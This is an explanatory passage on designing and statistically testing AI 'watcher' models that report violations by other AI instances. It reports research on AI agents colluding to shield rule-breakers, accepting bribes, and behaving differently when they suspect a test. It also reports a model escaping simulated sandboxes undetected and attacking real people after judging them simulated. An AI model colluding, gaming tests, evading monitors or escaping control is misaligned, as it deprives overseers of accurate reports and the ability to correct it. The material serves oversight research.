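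The developer should run each test with and without the rewards and penalties, assigning instances to the two versions at random. Otherwise it will not know whether the scheme caused any good results or the model would have reported anyway.

### How many trials

If a watcher passes every one of n independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which

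(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 200 trials, p is about 1.5%. So even if a watcher model refused 200 bribes in a row, about 15 of 1,000 instances could still accept if each were offered one. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed for other questions. For comparisons, this number gives an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference.

| Question | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below 1.5%? | 200 without a failure |
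| Is it below 0.3%? | 1,000 without a failure |
| Does a watcher report 80% of violations, to within 5 percentage points? | 250 planted violations |
| Does one model notice 80% of violations and another only 73%? | 570 planted violations for each |
| Is the false-alarm rate 5%, to within 1.4 points? | 1,000 ordinary clean tasks |
| Does a check that really clears 85% of innocent instances clear more than 75%? | 100 for each kind of instance that others might blame |

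The lower the false-alarm rate being tested, the more data the test needs. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) used 3,894 episodes without collusion to measure detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and even with that many episodes, the rate allowed only four false alarms.

Trials from the same run provide less evidence than independent trials, because an instance that has accepted one bribe will probably accept another. Suppose the developer collects its 200 trials from 20 runs of ten tasks, and the correlation within a run is 0.5. By the formula for independent votes among judges, those trials provide only as much evidence as about 36 independent ones. Even if the developer saw no failures, the true failure rate could be about 8%. Cahyono treated each pair's whole history as the unit when calculating margins of error, to avoid overstating the evidence. More runs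 with new instances are therefore more useful than longer runs, except for testing whether collusion develops over time.

### What silence and frequent reports can mean

After the tests, the developer has to judge the scheme by its results in ordinary use, and the number of reports alone is a poor guide. Watchers may be silent because no instance is breaking the rules or because the watchers have agreed not to report. Frequent reports may come from vigilant watchers or from watchers that accuse everyone in the hope of a reward. The table shows what the developer would see in 1,000 tasks under different explanations, if its audits are accurate.

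| What is happening | Reports | Share confirmed | Violations per 100 random audits of unreported tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks contain violations, and watchers report every alarm | 88 | 46% | 1.1 |
| 1% contain violations, and watchers report every alarm | 58 | 14% | 0.2 |
| 1% contain violations, and watchers have stopped reporting | 0 | None to confirm | 1 |
| 5% contain violations, and watchers conceal all of them and report nothing | 0 | None to confirm | 5 |
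| 5% contain violations, and watchers shield half the offenders they notice | 68 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 5% contain violations, and watchers accuse everyone | 1,000 | 5% | No unreported tasks |

Shielding would be hard to detect from reports alone, because the number of reports falls by less than a quarter and the lower share of reports confirmed could also mean that instances are behaving better. The random audits can be used to distinguish the two, since they find nearly three times as many violations under shielding but fewer if behavior has improved.

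The developer needs a rule for how many violations to tolerate. Suppose it investigates if it finds six or more violations in 200 random audits, which would take about 2,000 tasks. It would investigate honest watchers about 2 or 3% of the time and detect complete silence about 93% of the time when 5% of tasks contain violations. Detecting partial shielding reliably would take more audits.

Audits show that watchers missed violations, but not why. The watchers may be colluding, may have stopped reading, or may share a blind spot with the offenders. Giving the same logs to new watchers with no memory of the offenders can help identify the cause. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion ended completely when both agents' memories were wiped as the rewards stopped. If new watchers report what the old ones did not, the old watchers' history with the offenders is a likely cause. If the new watchers also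 report nothing, the developer should suspect a shared blind spot or an aim common to all copies.

Random audits are also useful only if the developer samples from all the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but did not cover a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity. A watcher that read every log it received could also have missed the fourth incident, if those logs did not include it.

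If reports are frequent, the share that is confirmed is the best guide, but the developer can also raise the reward R for a random half of the watchers. Watchers that already report every alarm should file few extra reports. If the higher reward mainly produces more refuted reports, the watchers are probably seeking the reward.

### Instances that suspect a test

Planted violations reveal watchers' normal behavior only if the watchers treat them like real ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

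The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in 96% of the episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The article also reports that OpenAI found agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. That would leave a developer with less evidence of why a watcher stayed silent.

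Monitors that see only actions may also miss more than they used to. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

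A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test measured shifted them substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. Developers may therefore gain more from hiding what a test measures than from hiding that it is a test.

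Another recent model did behave differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. A developer can run the same comparison on its watchers by telling a random half that the logs are part of a test. Detecting a change as large as Fable 5.2's would take about 30 trials in each half, but detecting one as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400.

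Without such a comparison, good results are hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

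Bad results are easier to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. A watcher that takes a bribe in a test has therefore failed, whatever it believed about the test.

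Testers can also compare how often a watcher reports planted violations with how often it reports real ones. In 5,000 tasks with 250 real violations, an honest watcher would report about 200, and a random tenth of the unreported tasks would contain about 5 more. Multiplying those 5 by ten gives an estimated 50 missed violations, or a reporting rate of 80%. If the same watcher reported 95% of equally difficult plants, it could probably tell the plants from real violations. Because the estimate of missed violations rests on only about five cases, a small gap between the two rates would be weak evidence of this.

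### Instructed and willing colluders

Mohsin and Rahman show that the quickest test for side deals, telling two instances to collude and seeing whether anyone notices, can mislead. They examined *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in simulated committees where some members had secret instructions to push the others towards the wrong decision. Published probes had seemed almost perfect at detecting collusion, but only because every colluder in the tests had received an instruction and no honest agent had.

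Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random non-colluder, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector and comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Published probe, colluders against agents that refused | 0.46 |
| Best new probe, same comparison | 1.00 |
| Best new probe, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
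| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The best new probe had mostly learned to recognise the instruction. The probe trained on free choices had learned something about the decision itself, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On published episodes in which agents began colluding without any instruction, the new probe did no better than guessing. A simple word count scored 0.89 because those agents discussed the arrangement openly.

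The committees used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and watchers read logs rather than internal activity. A developer who plants a violation by telling an instance to alter a test can easily leave that instruction in the log, and a watcher can then report the instruction without examining the code. The developer should remove such instructions before a watcher sees the log, or use violations that instances committed on their own. Impossible tasks are a good source of these.

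To test a detector of side deals, the developer can give every pair the same opportunity and let each instance decide. Comparing the instances that accept with those that refuse shows whether the detector is responding to the offer or to the decision. The results should also cover every attempt and include detection before the outcome is known. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote, so a watcher that read only the public discussion would have had little to report.

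Fewer agents collude when they choose freely than when they are instructed to, so tests that leave the choice to them take longer. Instructed offenders are useful for checking that reports reach the developer and that the audits work, but they are a poor guide to how often side deals will occur or what they will look like. Instructed agents are also a poor guide to false accusations, since the prompted and fine-tuned agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* lied in different situations.

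### After a failed test or a new model

A developer that finds collusion will probably change the rewards first, but that may not be enough. When Cahyono told pairs of agents that the rewards had stopped, they still colluded in 56%, 97% and 100% of episodes, depending on the model. A message that named the violation, combined with the 10-point charge, reduced collusion to 19% in GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86% in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When a new agent replaced one of the pair while the rewards continued, it often colluded too. Deleting part of the pair's memory usually did not stop the collusion.

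Making the rule possible to follow worked much better. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 trials. Before adjusting any points, a developer should check whether its instances can follow its instructions. For example, an instance that has to fix a bug without changing a test can't comply if the test is wrong.

Training may also help. *PROVE* (2026) trained agents in the same kind of mutual checking, using verified evidence, and collusion nearly disappeared, even in runs longer than those used for training. Wrong acceptances fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of all verdicts, while the agents solved their own tasks about as often as before. A developer that trains its watchers this way needs new plants afterwards, because good results on the old ones would show only that the watchers had learned the test.

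A new model requires new tests because one model's results can be a poor guide to the next's, as Fable 5.1's were to Fable 5.2's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI discovered this during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests from the failures. A developer could likewise start a new model on a small share of its tasks. Until the new watchers have passed their tests, the developer could audit 22% of that work at random, which in the assembled design is enough to deter tampering even if the watchers report nothing.
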